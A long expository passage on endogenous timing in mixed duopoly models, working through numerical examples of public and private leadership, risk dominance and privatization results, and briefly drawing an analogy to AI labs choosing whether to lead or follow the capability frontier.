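# Leading or following: the order of moves between a welfare-oriented firm and a profit-seeking rival, and its bearing on AI labs

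## Two firms, two objectives and the order of moves

A mixed duopoly is a market with two firms, one of which maximizes social welfare while the other maximizes profit. With more than two firms, it is called a mixed oligopoly. The welfare-maximizing firm is often state-owned, so economists call it the public firm and its rival the private firm. Lee, Choi and Lee (2020), in *Endogenous Timing in a Mixed Duopoly with Vertically Related Markets*, give the example of liquefied natural gas in South Korea, where the state-owned KOGAS competes with two private companies. Since the 1980s economists have asked whether the public firm does more good by committing to an output or a price first, or by waiting to see what the private firm does and then responding. The order affects what both firms choose, and therefore what consumers pay and what the firms earn.

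A safety-motivated lab, meaning an AI developer whose stated aim gives weight to avoiding catastrophe as well as to revenue, faces a similar choice. It can build the most advanced systems itself and try to shape what its rivals do, or it can let rivals set the frontier (the capability level of the most advanced AI system at a given time) and respond to them. Mixed duopoly theory is a natural place to look for guidance because it analyzes this kind of choice for a firm with broad aims and a rival with narrow ones. The fit is loose, since labs also need revenue and more than two of them compete. The word "leader" also has a different meaning in each field. In the economic models, it is the firm that commits first where its rival can see it, even if it commits to a small output, while in discussions of AI it is usually the company with the most capable system.

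### Welfare, reactions and the three orders of play

Welfare in these models is a sum of money amounts. *Cournot Vs Stackelberg Equilibria with a Public Enterprise and International Competition* (Cornes and Sepahvand, 2003) defines it as consumer surplus plus the profits of the home industry, weighted equally. Consumer surplus is the most that buyers would have paid minus what they do pay. Some modellers count every firm's profits, while Cornes and Sepahvand leave out those of a foreign rival. Some models also subtract the damage that production does to outsiders.

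*Endogenous Timing in Duopoly* (Fonseca, Müller and Normann, 2005) uses a market with two private firms, in which the price equals 30 minus total output and each unit costs 6 to make. A firm's reaction function lists its best action for each action of its rival. Here a firm finds its best output by subtracting its rival's output from 24 and halving the result, so the best answer to 12 units is 6, and the best answer to 8 units is 8. In simultaneous play, both firms act without seeing the other's choice. Economists call this Cournot competition when the firms set quantities and Bertrand competition when they set prices. In equilibrium, each firm's output is the best answer to the other's, so each makes 8 units. The price is then 14 and each firm makes a profit of 64.

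If one firm commits first, it can choose its most profitable output knowing how the other will respond. It produces 12 units, the follower produces 6, and the price falls to 12. The leader earns 72 and the follower 36. This is a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed leadership in 1934. With the same demand and costs, welfare (counting both firms' profits) is 256 when the firms move simultaneously and 270 when one leads, because consumers gain more from the lower price than the firms lose. The order of moves changes welfare here even though both firms care only about profit.

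In a mixed duopoly it matters which firm goes first, so there are three cases to compare:

| Order | First | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous play | Both firms choose, neither seeing the other's choice | The market clears |
| Public leadership | The public firm commits | The private firm sees this and responds |
| Private leadership | The private firm commits | The public firm sees this and responds |

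Much depends on which way the reaction functions slope. Actions are strategic substitutes for a firm if its best response to more of the rival's action is less of its own. Outputs usually work this way, because when a rival produces more, the price drops and it pays to produce less. Actions are strategic complements if the best response is instead to do more, as with prices, where a rival's increase leaves room to raise one's own. On a graph with one firm's output on each axis, the two reaction functions in the example are downward-sloping lines that cross at 8 and 8, the outcome of simultaneous play. A leader can choose any point on the follower's line, and in the example it chooses the point where it produces 12 and the follower produces 6.

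### What a leader can count on

A firm that can commit never does worse as leader than in simultaneous play, because it could always commit to the action it would have taken in simultaneous play. The follower's best response would then be, by definition, its own simultaneous action, so the leader would get its simultaneous payoff. The leader therefore chooses a different action only if the payoff is at least as high. In the example, a leader that commits to 8 units still earns 64, and it prefers 12 units because they bring 72. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi (2010), in *Endogenous timing game with non-monotonic reaction functions*, write this as a chain of inequalities that holds whatever the slopes of the reaction functions.

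The argument does not depend on the leader wanting profit. Cornes and Sepahvand apply it to a public firm with a foreign rival, where price is 10 minus total output and each firm's costs rise with the square of its output. Their functions give welfare of 26.39 in simultaneous play, where the public firm produces 5 units, and 26.47 when it leads and produces about 4.7 (their table prints ten times these values). The public firm achieves this tiny gain by producing less, which prompts its rival to produce more.

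The argument requires that the commitment be binding, that the rival see it, and that there be only one rival. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) confirm that leadership is advantageous in a broad class of two-player games, but report that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players. That is a significant restriction for an industry with several competing labs.

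Even with two firms, the guarantee covers only how leading compares with simultaneous play, not how it compares with following. In price competition, a firm can earn more by following than by leading. *Endogenous Price Leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 2001) studies two firms with similar but not identical products, where each firm's sales fall with its own price and rise with its rival's. If production costs nothing, the firms are alike, and each faces demand of 100 × (1 − own price + 0.8 × rival's price), the paper's formulas give each firm a profit of about 69 in simultaneous play. When one firm moves first, the leader earns about 72 and the follower about 83.

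The follower earns more than the leader because the leader can gain from moving first only by raising its price, which the follower then undercuts. The leader charges 1.03, instead of the 0.83 it would charge in simultaneous play, because it knows that the follower will raise its price too. The follower goes up only to 0.91. If it matched the leader's price, both firms would earn the same profit. By undercutting, the follower earns more than that, while the leader loses sales and earns less.

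Von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, proves that under fairly mild conditions the follower in a symmetric duopoly earns either more than the leader or less than it would in simultaneous play. A mixed duopoly is not symmetric, because its firms have different objectives, so the result need not carry over. Whether a public firm should lead or follow has to be worked out in each model.

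### Letting the firms choose when to move

So far the order of moves has been an assumption. Von Stackelberg already saw the difficulty, as van Damme and Hurkens recount: firms have preferences over the roles, and an order is stable only if it fits those preferences. Hamilton and Slutsky (1988), in *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly Games*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1990, made the order itself something the firms decide. Their observable delay game has two stages:

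1. Each firm announces, at the same time as the other, whether it will act early or late. The announcement binds the firm to a time but says nothing about the output or price it will choose.
2. Both firms learn the announcements and then act at the times they announced. If the times differ, the late firm sees the early firm's choice before making its own. If the times coincide, the firms play simultaneously.

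One solves the game by working backwards from the last move. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that are best answers to each other both in the whole game and in what remains of it after any possible move, including moves the firms never make. This rules out empty threats. In the quantity example, a follower might threaten to answer the leader's 12 units by also producing 12, which would push the price down to cost and leave both firms with no profit. But once the leader has produced 12, the follower earns 36 by producing 6 and zero by carrying out the threat, so the leader has no reason to believe it.

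With the second stage solved in this way, only the choice between early and late remains. For the two private quantity-setters the payoffs are as follows, with firm 1's profit first:

| | Firm 2 early | Firm 2 late |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 early** | 64, 64 | 72, 36 |
| **Firm 1 late** | 36, 72 | 64, 64 |

If firm 2 moves early, firm 1 earns 64 by moving early and 36 by moving late. If firm 2 moves late, firm 1 earns 72 by moving early and 64 by moving late. Moving early is better in both cases, and the same holds for firm 2. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, therefore, both firms move early and play simultaneously. Each wants to lead, but neither can because its rival is unwilling to follow.

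The price-setting firms from above face a different table:

| | Firm 2 early | Firm 2 late |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 early** | 69, 69 | 72, 83 |
| **Firm 1 late** | 83, 72 | 69, 69 |

Here each firm does best to wait if its rival moves early and to move early if its rival waits. The game has two equilibria in which neither firm randomizes its timing, and in each of them one firm leads and the other follows. Both firms prefer either equilibrium to moving simultaneously, though each would rather follow than lead.

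The two tables illustrate Hamilton and Slutsky's general result, which Lee and colleagues summarize by slope: firms move sequentially if both reaction functions slope upward, and simultaneously if both slope downward. Amir (1995), in *Endogenous Timing in Two-Player Games*, gave a counterexample and showed that the prediction also requires each firm's payoff to always rise or always fall as the rival does more. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi then worked out every combination of slopes and payoff effects. Besides slope, the order of moves depends on whether the two firms are affected in the same way when the other does more. Two private quantity-setters are, because each loses when the other produces more, and so are two private price-setters, because each gains when the other charges more.

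| Reaction functions | Each firm's action affects the other in the same direction | In opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| Both slope down | Simultaneous play | Sequential, either firm leading |
| Both slope up | Sequential, either firm leading | Simultaneous play |
| One down, one up | The firm whose function slopes down leads | The firm whose function slopes up leads |

A mixed duopoly generally belongs in the right-hand column. The private firm loses profit when the public firm produces more, but more private output serves the public firm's objective as long as buyers value it above what it costs to make. A public leader therefore holds back its output to encourage the private firm, and the private firm gains by following. In Cornes and Sepahvand's example, the foreign firm's profit rises from 4.17 to 4.67 when it lets the public firm go first. Under the theorem, play is then sequential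 when reaction functions fall, as Debashis Pal found for mixed markets in 1998, and simultaneous when firms set prices. Both results are the reverse of those for two private firms.

### When either firm could lead

When two orders of moves are stable, either firm could go first, and the firms may disagree about which should. Thomas Schelling described the danger in 1960: committing helps a player if the other side stays flexible, but both can do very badly if both commit. Risk dominance, which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced in 1988, is a standard tool for choosing between two equilibria. The idea is that players who are unsure which equilibrium to expect will settle on the less risky one. In a game with two choices per player, the test multiplies what one player would lose by deviating alone from an equilibrium by what the other would lose by doing the same. The equilibrium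 with the larger product is risk-dominant.

van Damme and Hurkens (1996), in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*, apply this to a second game of Hamilton and Slutsky's, the action commitment game. In that game a firm that moves early must fix its quantity without knowing whether its rival is also moving early, so both can end up committed to a leader's output. Take the earlier market, but let firm 1's unit cost be 10 while firm 2's stays at 6. Their formulas give a leader's output of 8 for firm 1 and 14 for firm 2, and these profits if each firm either commits to that output or waits:

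| | Firm 2 commits | Firm 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 commits** | −16, 28 | 32, 64 |
| **Firm 1 waits** | 9, 98 | 28.4, 87.1 |

If the firms expect firm 2 to lead, firm 1 would lose 25 by committing as well (from 9 down to −16), and firm 2 would lose 10.9 by waiting. The product of these losses is about 272. If they expect firm 1 to lead, firm 1 would lose 3.6 by waiting and firm 2 would lose 36 by committing, for a product of 128. Leadership by the low-cost firm is therefore the safer expectation, since the high-cost firm would gain little by leading and lose much more if both commit.

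The product rule can give the wrong answer when players have more than two actions. A firm in the action commitment game can commit to any quantity or price, and the table leaves most of these out. For such games, Harsanyi and Selten's full definition starts from each player's uncertainty about the other and follows how their expectations adjust until they agree. Van Damme and Hurkens found that the product rule and the full definition pick the same leader when firms set quantities, but different leaders when firms set prices. The observable delay game avoids this problem because each firm has only two choices, early or late, once the second stage is solved, so the product rule applies directly.

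## Theory with a fixed order: the public firm as leader, equal or follower

Early modellers of mixed markets fixed the order of moves in advance, often making the public firm the leader. They then solved for the equilibrium and compared its welfare with an alternative. Capuano and De Feo (2006), in *Mixed duopoly, privatization and the shadow cost of public funds*, connect public leadership with the theory of the second best, which concerns what a policymaker should do when a fault elsewhere in the economy cannot be corrected. Here the fault is that a private firm restricts its output to keep the price above its marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. Hagen, Rees and Bös concluded between 1979 and 1986 that the public firm should then depart from marginal cost pricing too, and that the best departure is the one a Stackelberg leader would choose.

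### A public firm that waits

Beato and Mas-Colell (1984), in *The marginal cost pricing rule as a regulation mechanism in mixed markets*, reversed the roles by having the private firm commit first. The two firms choose quantities, and their marginal costs rise with output. The public firm can no longer influence private production when it moves, so it produces until what buyers would pay for another unit equals what that unit would cost to make. Marginal cost pricing, which the second-best theorists had advised against, is therefore the right rule for a public follower.

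According to Capuano and De Feo, Beato and Mas-Colell give conditions under which welfare is higher when the public firm follows than when it leads, but they don't prove that following is always better. A welfare-maximizing firm prices at marginal cost whether it moves second or simultaneously, because in both cases it takes private output as given. Any gain from moving second must therefore come from the private firm, which behaves differently when it knows that the public firm will respond.

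### Rising costs and one private rival

De Fraja and Delbono (1989), in *Alternative Strategies of a Public Enterprise in Oligopoly*, built the model that later work has used most. One public firm competes with n private firms. The price equals a minus total output, and a firm that produces q units has costs of f + (k/2)q², so its marginal cost, kq, rises with output at rate k. Poyago-Theotoky, in the 2024 survey *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises*, explains that marginal cost has to rise for the private firms to stay in the market. If every firm had the same constant unit cost, the public firm would expand until the price fell to that cost, and the private firms would produce nothing.

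De Fraja and Delbono compare four regimes:

- The public firm maximizes welfare and commits first.
- The public firm maximizes welfare and moves at the same time as the private firms.
- The public firm maximizes profit, like the others, and all firms move at the same time.
- The government owns the whole industry and runs every firm to maximize welfare.

Private leadership is missing from the list. Hamada and Li (2014) added it to the same model in *混合寡占市場における民営化前後の社会厚生比較* (a comparison of welfare before and after privatization).

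The simplest version has one private firm, a = 1, k = 1 and no fixed cost. The price is then 1 minus total output, and each firm's cost is half its output squared. To find its best output, the public firm subtracts private output from 1 and halves the result. The private firm subtracts public output from 1 and takes a third. The formulas give these outcomes:

| Regime | Public output | Private output | Price | Welfare | Private profit |
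|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximize profit, simultaneous play | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.500 | 0.3125 | 0.0938 |
| Mixed duopoly, simultaneous play | 2/5 | 1/5 | 0.400 | 0.3200 | 0.0600 |
| Public leadership | 5/14 | 3/14 | 0.429 | 0.3214 | 0.0689 |
| Private leadership | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0.375 | 0.3281 | 0.0625 |
| Nationalization | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.3333 | – |

Nationalization gives the best attainable welfare, 1/3, because both firms price at marginal cost and share production equally. With costs that rise this way, an equal split is the cheapest way to make any given total. When the firms in the mixed duopoly move simultaneously, total output is too low, at 0.60 instead of 0.67, and production is split inefficiently. The public firm makes twice as much as its rival, so its last unit costs 0.40, compared with 0.20 for the private firm's.

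A public leader can improve on this by producing less. At an output of 2/5, its last unit costs exactly what buyers pay for it, so giving up a little output does almost no harm. The private firm makes a third of a unit more for each unit the public firm gives up, and initially an extra private unit is worth 0.20 more to buyers than it costs. The public firm stops cutting at 5/14, where its own last unit is worth 1/14 more than it costs and the private firm's is worth 3/14 more. A further cut would lose 1/14 per unit and gain a third of 3/14, which is the same amount.

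This raises the price and lowers consumer surplus from 0.180 to 0.163. Welfare rises by 0.0014, less than half a percent, only because the more even split lowers total production costs and because welfare includes the firms' profits. The price is still below the all-private level. Delbono states in *Efficienza in oligopolio* that, in this model, a public leader's price is always above its own marginal cost and below the price that profit-maximizing firms would set in simultaneous play.

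Private leadership does better because the private firm finds it profitable to produce more. When the firms move simultaneously, it produces 1/5, since it takes public output as fixed and each extra unit would lower the price by the full amount. As leader, it knows that the public firm will cut half a unit for every unit it adds. The price therefore falls only half as fast, so the private firm expands to 1/4 and the public firm cuts its output to 3/8. Total output rises to 0.625 and consumer surplus to 0.195, and production is split more evenly between the firms.

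Private leadership therefore raises welfare much more than public leadership does. Welfare under simultaneous play is 0.0133 below the best attainable level. Public leadership closes about a tenth of that gap, and private leadership closes about three fifths. A public leader can get the private firm to produce more only by producing too little itself. A public follower does not have to do this, because it chooses the best output given what the private firm has already produced.

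Some of this holds well beyond the example. Amir and De Feo (2014), in *Endogenous timing in a mixed duopoly*, study a public firm and a foreign rival under general demand and cost functions. They prove that if outputs are strategic substitutes for both firms, the public firm produces less and the private firm more than in simultaneous play, whichever firm leads. For De Fraja and Delbono's model, which has linear demand and quadratic costs, Hamada and Li find that welfare, the public firm's objective, is highest when the private firms lead and the public firm follows, lower when the public firm leads, and lowest in simultaneous play. This ranking holds for every number of private firms and every value of k.

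### Committing to a rule

The comparison so far assumes that a leader commits to a quantity. Harris and Wiens considered a different commitment in 1980. In their model, as Capuano and De Feo describe it, a dominant public firm announces that it will produce the difference between the socially best total output and whatever the private firms produce.

In the example, the best total output is 2/3. Under this rule the private firm cannot move the price, because the public firm would offset any change in private output. The private firm therefore takes the price of 1/3 as fixed and expands until its marginal cost reaches 1/3, which happens at an output of 1/3. The public firm makes the other 1/3, and welfare is at its maximum. The public firm acts last but achieves more than an ordinary follower because it committed to its response in advance.

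The private firm has to believe that the public firm will keep to the rule even when the rule is costly. If the private firm produced only 1/4, the rule would require the public firm to produce 5/12, and the public firm's last unit would cost 0.417 to make and sell for 0.333. A public firm free to choose its best response would produce only 3/8. If the private firm expects that, the outcome is again that of ordinary private leadership.

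### When there are many private firms

The best-known result of De Fraja and Delbono concerns simultaneous play. When there are enough private firms, welfare is higher if the public firm maximizes profit than if it maximizes welfare. In their working paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Welfare Maximizing Oligopolist*, De Fraja and Delbono (1986) called this "rather paradoxical". The table shows welfare with a = 1 and k = 1, for different numbers of private firms:

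| Regime | 1 private firm | 3 private firms | 10 private firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous play, public firm maximizes welfare | 0.3200 | 0.3878 | 0.4541 |
| Simultaneous play, public firm maximizes profit | 0.3125 | 0.3889 | 0.4556 |
| Public leadership | 0.3214 | 0.3906 | 0.4557 |
| Private leadership | 0.3281 | 0.3958 | 0.4571 |
| Nationalization | 0.3333 | 0.4000 | 0.4583 |

With three private firms and simultaneous play, a public firm that maximizes welfare makes 2/7 and each private firm makes 1/7. If the public firm maximizes profit instead, all four firms make 1/6. Total output falls from 0.714 to 0.667, which lowers the value of the goods to buyers by 0.0147. But total production costs fall by 0.0159, because the public firm no longer makes units that its rivals could make more cheaply, so welfare rises slightly.

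Adding private firms shifts the balance further in this direction. Poyago-Theotoky explains that the more private firms there are, the less total output falls when the public firm switches to maximizing profit, and the more private production expands to replace the public firm's. Competition among many firms already keeps the price near their marginal costs, so there is little underproduction left for a public firm to correct. But production is still split unevenly. With k = 1, a public firm that maximizes welfare in simultaneous play produces twice as much as each private firm, however many there are.

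"Enough" private firms can be a small number. Hamada and Li find that maximizing welfare is always better with one or two private firms. With k = 1, maximizing profit is better with three or more. The threshold can be higher if costs rise more steeply, and their formula gives seven for k = 5.

A public firm can raise welfare by pursuing profit because its goal affects how much private firms expect it to produce, and so how much they produce themselves. If private outputs were fixed, maximizing welfare would by definition give the highest welfare. But private firms produce less when they expect the public firm to produce until price equals its marginal cost than when they expect it to maximize profit. The profit goal therefore helps only if they believe the public firm will stick to it. Selling the firm is one way to convince them, which is why Capuano and De Feo read the result as a case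 in which privatization raises welfare even if private owners run the firm no more efficiently.

A public leader can commit to the output a profit maximizer would choose without adopting the goal of profit. With three private firms, it could commit to 1/6, each of them would respond with 1/6, and welfare would be 0.3889, the same as if every firm maximized profit. It could also commit to its output from simultaneous play, which guarantees welfare of at least 0.3878. Both guarantees hold with several followers because the model gives them only one joint response to each public output. The leader's best output is 7/32, which gives welfare of 0.3906. Public leadership therefore gives higher welfare than the all-private market for any number of private firms, though with ten of them the advantage is only about 0.0001.

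Waiting also avoids the problem, because a welfare-maximizing follower always does better than the all-private market in simultaneous play. But a follower might do better still by maximizing profit while the private firms still lead. Hamada and Li show that this never happens with eleven or fewer private firms. With twelve it can happen for some values of k, and for k = 1 the change comes at 42 firms by their formula.

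### Whether the firms would accept their roles

Whether the public firm in a given market should be sold can depend on the order of moves the modeller assumes. Selling it is the better policy if it moves simultaneously with many private firms, but keeping it is better if it leads. Capuano and De Feo (2009) make this point about De Fraja and Delbono's results, and Delbono wrote that conclusions in this literature are extremely sensitive to assumptions about costs and the order of moves.

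Cornes and Sepahvand (2005), in *Market distortions and public enterprise strategies in an international mixed oligopoly*, found the same dependence on the order of moves in a market with foreign firms, where the government can also use tariffs and subsidies. In their model, a public firm adds a distortion to the market when it moves at the same time as its rivals, but not when it moves first. They argue that earlier findings in favour of privatization resulted from an "arbitrary and unjustified" assumption about the order of play, not from public ownership itself.

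Poyago-Theotoky notes that Beato and Mas-Colell do not justify their assumption that the public firm follows. Amir and De Feo, however, credit them with arguing that a dominant public firm can secure the follower's role on its own, but call the claim "tenuous". A public firm that decides to wait cannot make the private firm go first, and the private firm may prefer to wait as well.

In the one-rival example, the private firm earns more as follower (0.0689) than as leader (0.0625). Welfare is also highest when the public firm follows, so each firm wants the other to commit first. If both wait, they end up moving simultaneously, which gives the lowest welfare and the lowest private profit of the three orders. The fixed-order model gives these payoffs but cannot predict which firm, if either, will agree to move first. Predicting that requires a model in which the firms choose when to move, such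 as Hamilton and Slutsky's observable delay game.

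## Theory with a chosen order: why the public firm tends to follow

In *Endogenous timing in a mixed oligopoly*, Pal (1998) let a public firm and its private rivals choose when to move by playing the observable delay game. According to the summary of his findings in *Does Timing of Decisions in a Mixed Duopoly Matter?* (Balogh and Tasnádi, 2011), the firms never move simultaneously. An equilibrium in which the private firms go first and the public firm follows always exists, but public leadership is an equilibrium only in special cases.

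### Constant costs and a less efficient public firm

Lu (2005), in *Endogenous Timing in a Mixed Oligopoly with Foreign Competitors*, extends Pal's model and sets out its assumptions. The firms make the same product and choose quantities, and the price falls in a straight line as total output rises. Each firm has a constant unit cost and no fixed costs. The unit cost is the same for all the private firms and higher for the public firm. This difference keeps the private firms in the market, as rising costs do in De Fraja and Delbono's model.

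Suppose there is one private firm, the price is 10 minus total output, and a unit costs the private firm nothing and the public firm 1. The public firm wants to produce until the price equals its cost of 1, which happens when total output reaches 9. Its best output is therefore 9 minus whatever the private firm makes. The private firm's best output is half of what remains after subtracting public output from 10. The three orders of play give these outcomes:

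| Order | Public output | Private output | Price | Consumer surplus | Public profit | Private profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous play | 8 | 1 | 1 | 40.5 | 0 | 1 | 41.5 |
| Public leadership | 6 | 2 | 2 | 32 | 6 | 4 | 42 |
| Private leadership | 0 | 9 | 1 | 40.5 | 0 | 9 | 49.5 |

Welfare is highest, at 50, when the private firm makes 10 units and the public firm makes none. When the firms move simultaneously, welfare is 8.5 lower. Of that loss, 8 is what the public firm spends making 8 units that its rival could have made at no cost. The other 0.5 is lost because the firms make 9 units in total instead of 10.

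A public leader reduces the waste by producing less. For each unit it cuts, it saves 1 in costs and the private firm adds half a unit, so buyers lose only half a unit. Cutting output raises welfare until the price reaches 2, where that half unit is worth 1 to buyers. At that point the public firm produces 6 instead of 8. The waste falls from 8 to 6, but the loss from underproduction grows from 0.5 to 2, so welfare rises by only 0.5. Private leadership eliminates the waste and leaves a loss of 0.5 from underproduction.

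With these outcomes, the firms face the following choice of timing, with welfare first and private profit second:

| | Private firm early | Private firm late |
|---|---|---|
| **Public firm early** | 41.5, 1 | 42, 4 |
| **Public firm late** | 49.5, 9 | 41.5, 1 |

If the private firm moves early, the public firm does better to wait, because welfare is then 49.5 instead of 41.5. If the private firm waits, the public firm does better to move early, because welfare is then 42 instead of 41.5. The private firm also prefers not to move at the same time as the public firm, since it would then earn only 1. Both sequential orders are therefore equilibria, and simultaneous play is not. By contrast, when two private firms set quantities, they both move early.

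### A follower that sells nothing

When the private firm leads, the public firm produces nothing but still has a large effect on the market. Without it, the private firm would make 5 units, charge 5 and earn 25, and welfare would be 37.5. With the public firm as a follower, the private firm makes 9 units, charges 1 and earns 9.

The private firm expands because holding back would not raise the price. If it made only 5 units, the public firm would make another 4, the price would still be 1, and the private firm would earn 5. By making all 9 units itself, the private firm earns 9 and leaves the public firm nothing to supply. It stops at 9 because further output would push the price below 1 and reduce its revenue.

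The public firm's readiness to produce thus keeps the price from rising above its own unit cost. The announced rule that Harris and Wiens studied has a similar effect, but here the public firm needs no promise. If the private firm makes fewer than 9 units, the public firm's best response is to make the rest, because buyers value each of those units at 1 or more.

A less efficient public firm sets a higher cap on the private firm's price. If the public firm's unit cost were 2, the private leader would charge 2 and welfare would be 48. At a unit cost of 5 or more, the cap would no longer bind, because the private firm would not want to charge more than 5. The assumption of no fixed costs also matters, because the public firm sells nothing. If keeping its idle plant ready cost money, the public firm would still be worth having in the original example as long as the upkeep was below 12, the difference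 between welfare with the firm (49.5) and without it (37.5).

The public firm's goal also matters. If it maximized profit as a follower, it would cut only half a unit for each unit its rival added. The private leader would then make 5.5 units, the price would be 2.75, and welfare would be about 44.5. *Optimal Privatization Policy under Private Leadership in Mixed Oligopolies* (Lin and Matsumura, 2017) proves that, with constant costs, welfare is highest when a public follower gives no weight to its own profit. De Fraja and Delbono's paradox, in which pursuing profit can raise welfare, therefore does not arise for a public follower in this model. When unit costs rise with output, however, Lin and Matsumura find that some weight on profit does raise welfare.

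Consumers gain nothing when the order changes from simultaneous play to private leadership. The price is 1 in both cases, and the whole welfare gain of 8 goes to the private firm as profit. The public firm prefers to follow here because it gives its rival's profit the same weight as consumer surplus, which it would not do if the rival were foreign.

### Choosing between the two equilibria

Pal's timing game with one private firm does not settle which firm leads. In the example, though, both firms prefer the private firm to lead, because welfare and private profit are both higher when it does. The private firm prefers to lead whenever the gap between the price at which demand falls to zero and its own unit cost is more than five times the public firm's cost disadvantage. In the example, the gap is ten times that disadvantage.

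Private leadership is also the safer, or risk-dominant, choice here, because the product of the two firms' losses from deviating is larger than under public leadership. If the firms expect private leadership and one of them deviates, they end up in simultaneous play. Either firm would lose 8 by deviating, for a product of 64. If they expect public leadership instead, the public firm would lose 0.5 and the private firm 3, for a product of 1.5.

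By the same comparison, neither firm needs much confidence in the other for private leadership to come about. The public firm should wait if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 17 chance that its rival will move early. The private firm should move early if it thinks there is more than a 3 in 11 chance that the public firm will wait.

*On the Robustness of Private Leadership in Mixed Duopoly* (Matsumura and Ogawa, 2010) finds that private leadership is always risk-dominant in the mixed duopoly it studies. For Pal's duopoly, let a be the price at which demand disappears, measured above private unit cost, and let c be the public firm's cost disadvantage. The product of losses is c²(a − 2c)² for private leadership and 1.5c⁴ for public leadership. The first is larger whenever a is above 4c, and a public leader would produce nothing if a were lower.

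In *Inefficient but Robust Public Leadership*, Matsumura and Ogawa (2014) cite a more general result they proved in 2009, that if both firms in an observable delay game prefer the same equilibrium, it is also risk-dominant. Deviating from either sequential order leads to simultaneous play, so each firm's loss is measured against the same simultaneous-play payoff. Both firms therefore lose more by deviating from the order they both prefer.

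Risk dominance can also settle cases where the firms disagree. In the earlier example with rising costs and one private firm, each firm wants the other to go first. If the firms expect private leadership, the public firm would lose about 0.0081 in welfare by deviating, and the private firm would lose about 0.0025 in profit. If they expect public leadership, the corresponding losses are about 0.0014 and 0.0089. The product of the two losses is about 20 millionths under private leadership and 13 millionths under public leadership, so private leadership is still the safer expectation, though by a much smaller margin.

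### When a firm can produce again

In the observable delay game, each firm produces only once. *Endogenous Role in Mixed Markets* (Matsumura 2003) uses a model that Garth Saloner introduced in 1987, in which firms can produce in two periods before the market opens. After seeing what the other made in the first period, each firm can add to its own output but not reduce it.

Public leadership is never an equilibrium in this model, because the public leader's strategy depends on producing too little. In the constant-cost example, the public firm would make 6 units in the first period and hope that its rival would respond with 2. But the price would then be 2, and the public firm could still make more units at a cost of 1 each. It would do so because it maximizes welfare, and the private firm knows this. Matsumura explains that the public firm's low first-period output is therefore not a commitment.

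A private leader does not have this difficulty, because it aims to produce more than it would in simultaneous play, and it cannot undo the 9 units it makes in the first period. When both firms can act again, it is harder to commit to low output than to high output.

In the basic version of the model, both private leadership and the outcome of simultaneous play are equilibrium outcomes. The simultaneous outcome survives because the public firm may make its 8 units in the first period. The private firm then cannot displace those units by expanding, so it makes only 1. Matsumura then adds a small cost of storing first-period output, which leaves private leadership as the only equilibrium outcome. The public firm now has no reason to produce early, since doing so would cost more and discourage its rival from producing. If the public firm waits, the private firm can safely make 9 units first.

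This is a stronger argument for the public firm following than the one from risk dominance, because it rules out public leadership instead of making it less likely. It applies only if the public firm can still expand later. A public firm that can build only one plant of fixed size, for example, could commit to a small output and lead, as in Pal's model.

### More dates and more private firms

Pal also considered games with more than two dates. He concluded that, with one private firm, public leadership is an equilibrium only when there are two dates. Suppose there are three, and the public firm chooses the first and the private firm the second. The public firm would then prefer to move to the third date and become the follower, because this raises welfare from 42 to 49.5.

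Jacques (2004) corrected this conclusion in *Endogenous timing in a mixed oligopoly: a forgotten equilibrium*. As Balogh and Tasnádi report, he noted that public leadership is still an equilibrium if the public firm chooses the first date and the private firm the last. Neither firm can then reverse the order, because no date is earlier than the public firm's or later than the private firm's. The equilibrium is fragile because the private firm earns 4 on any date after the first, so it has no particular reason to choose the last one. If it chose an earlier one, the public firm would want to move after it.

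*Endogenous timing in a mixed oligopoly: another forgotten equilibrium* (Lu, 2007) added further equilibria in which the private firm moves on any date except the last and the public firm moves on any later date. The private firm leads in all of them, and the outputs and payoffs are the same. With three dates, three pairs of dates therefore produce private leadership and only one produces public leadership.

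With several private firms, public leadership is less stable, because a private firm may prefer to join the public firm in moving early. It would then lead the other private firms, which would cut their output in response. To see when this pays, keep the same unit costs but let the price be 100 minus total output, so that the market is large enough for all the firms to produce. If there are two dates, a private firm compares these profits:

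| Number of private firms | Profit when all of them follow the public firm | Profit of one that moves early with the public firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 16 | 27 |
| 4 | 25 | 64 |

With one or two private firms, no private firm gains by moving early, so public leadership is an equilibrium. With three or more, each private firm would rather move early with the public firm, and public leadership breaks down. (Lin and Matsumura give the threshold as more than three, but these profits show that three are enough.) If there are at least three dates, public leadership breaks down even with two private firms. Suppose the public firm moves on the first date and both private firms on the third. One private firm could raise its profit from 9 to 32 by moving on the second date and leading the other. Jacques's equilibrium therefore holds only with a single private firm.

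In this example, private leadership is an equilibrium for any number of private firms, as long as they would charge more than 1 without the public firm. Together they make 99 units and the price is 1, so three firms would earn 33 each. A firm that waited to move with the public firm would earn only 1. When there are more than two dates, the private firms all have to move on the first. If they waited until the second, any one of them could move on the first date, make all 99 units and leave nothing for the others.

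Lin and Matsumura show that the private leaders' behaviour does not depend on linear demand. As long as their combined output leaves something for the public firm to supply, each private leader can sell more without lowering the price, so the leaders expand until the public firm supplies nothing. This holds only if private competition alone would leave the price above the public firm's unit cost. If that cost is 1 and the price is 10 minus total output, the condition is met with up to eight private firms. Nine or more bring the price down to 1 or less by themselves, and the public firm has no effect.

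### When the products differ

So far the firms have sold identical products. In their 2014 paper, Matsumura and Ogawa let the products differ and find that the firms may settle on public leadership even though private leadership would give higher welfare. The price of each firm's product is α − βq − βδr, where q is the firm's own output and r is its rival's. The number δ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how closely the products compete. At 0 they do not compete, and near 1 they are almost identical. Unit costs are constant.

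Take α = 10, β = 1 and δ = 0.5, and let neither firm have any production costs. The public firm does not need a cost handicap here, because buyers want some of each product. The formulas give these outcomes:

| Order | Public output | Private output | Welfare | Private profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
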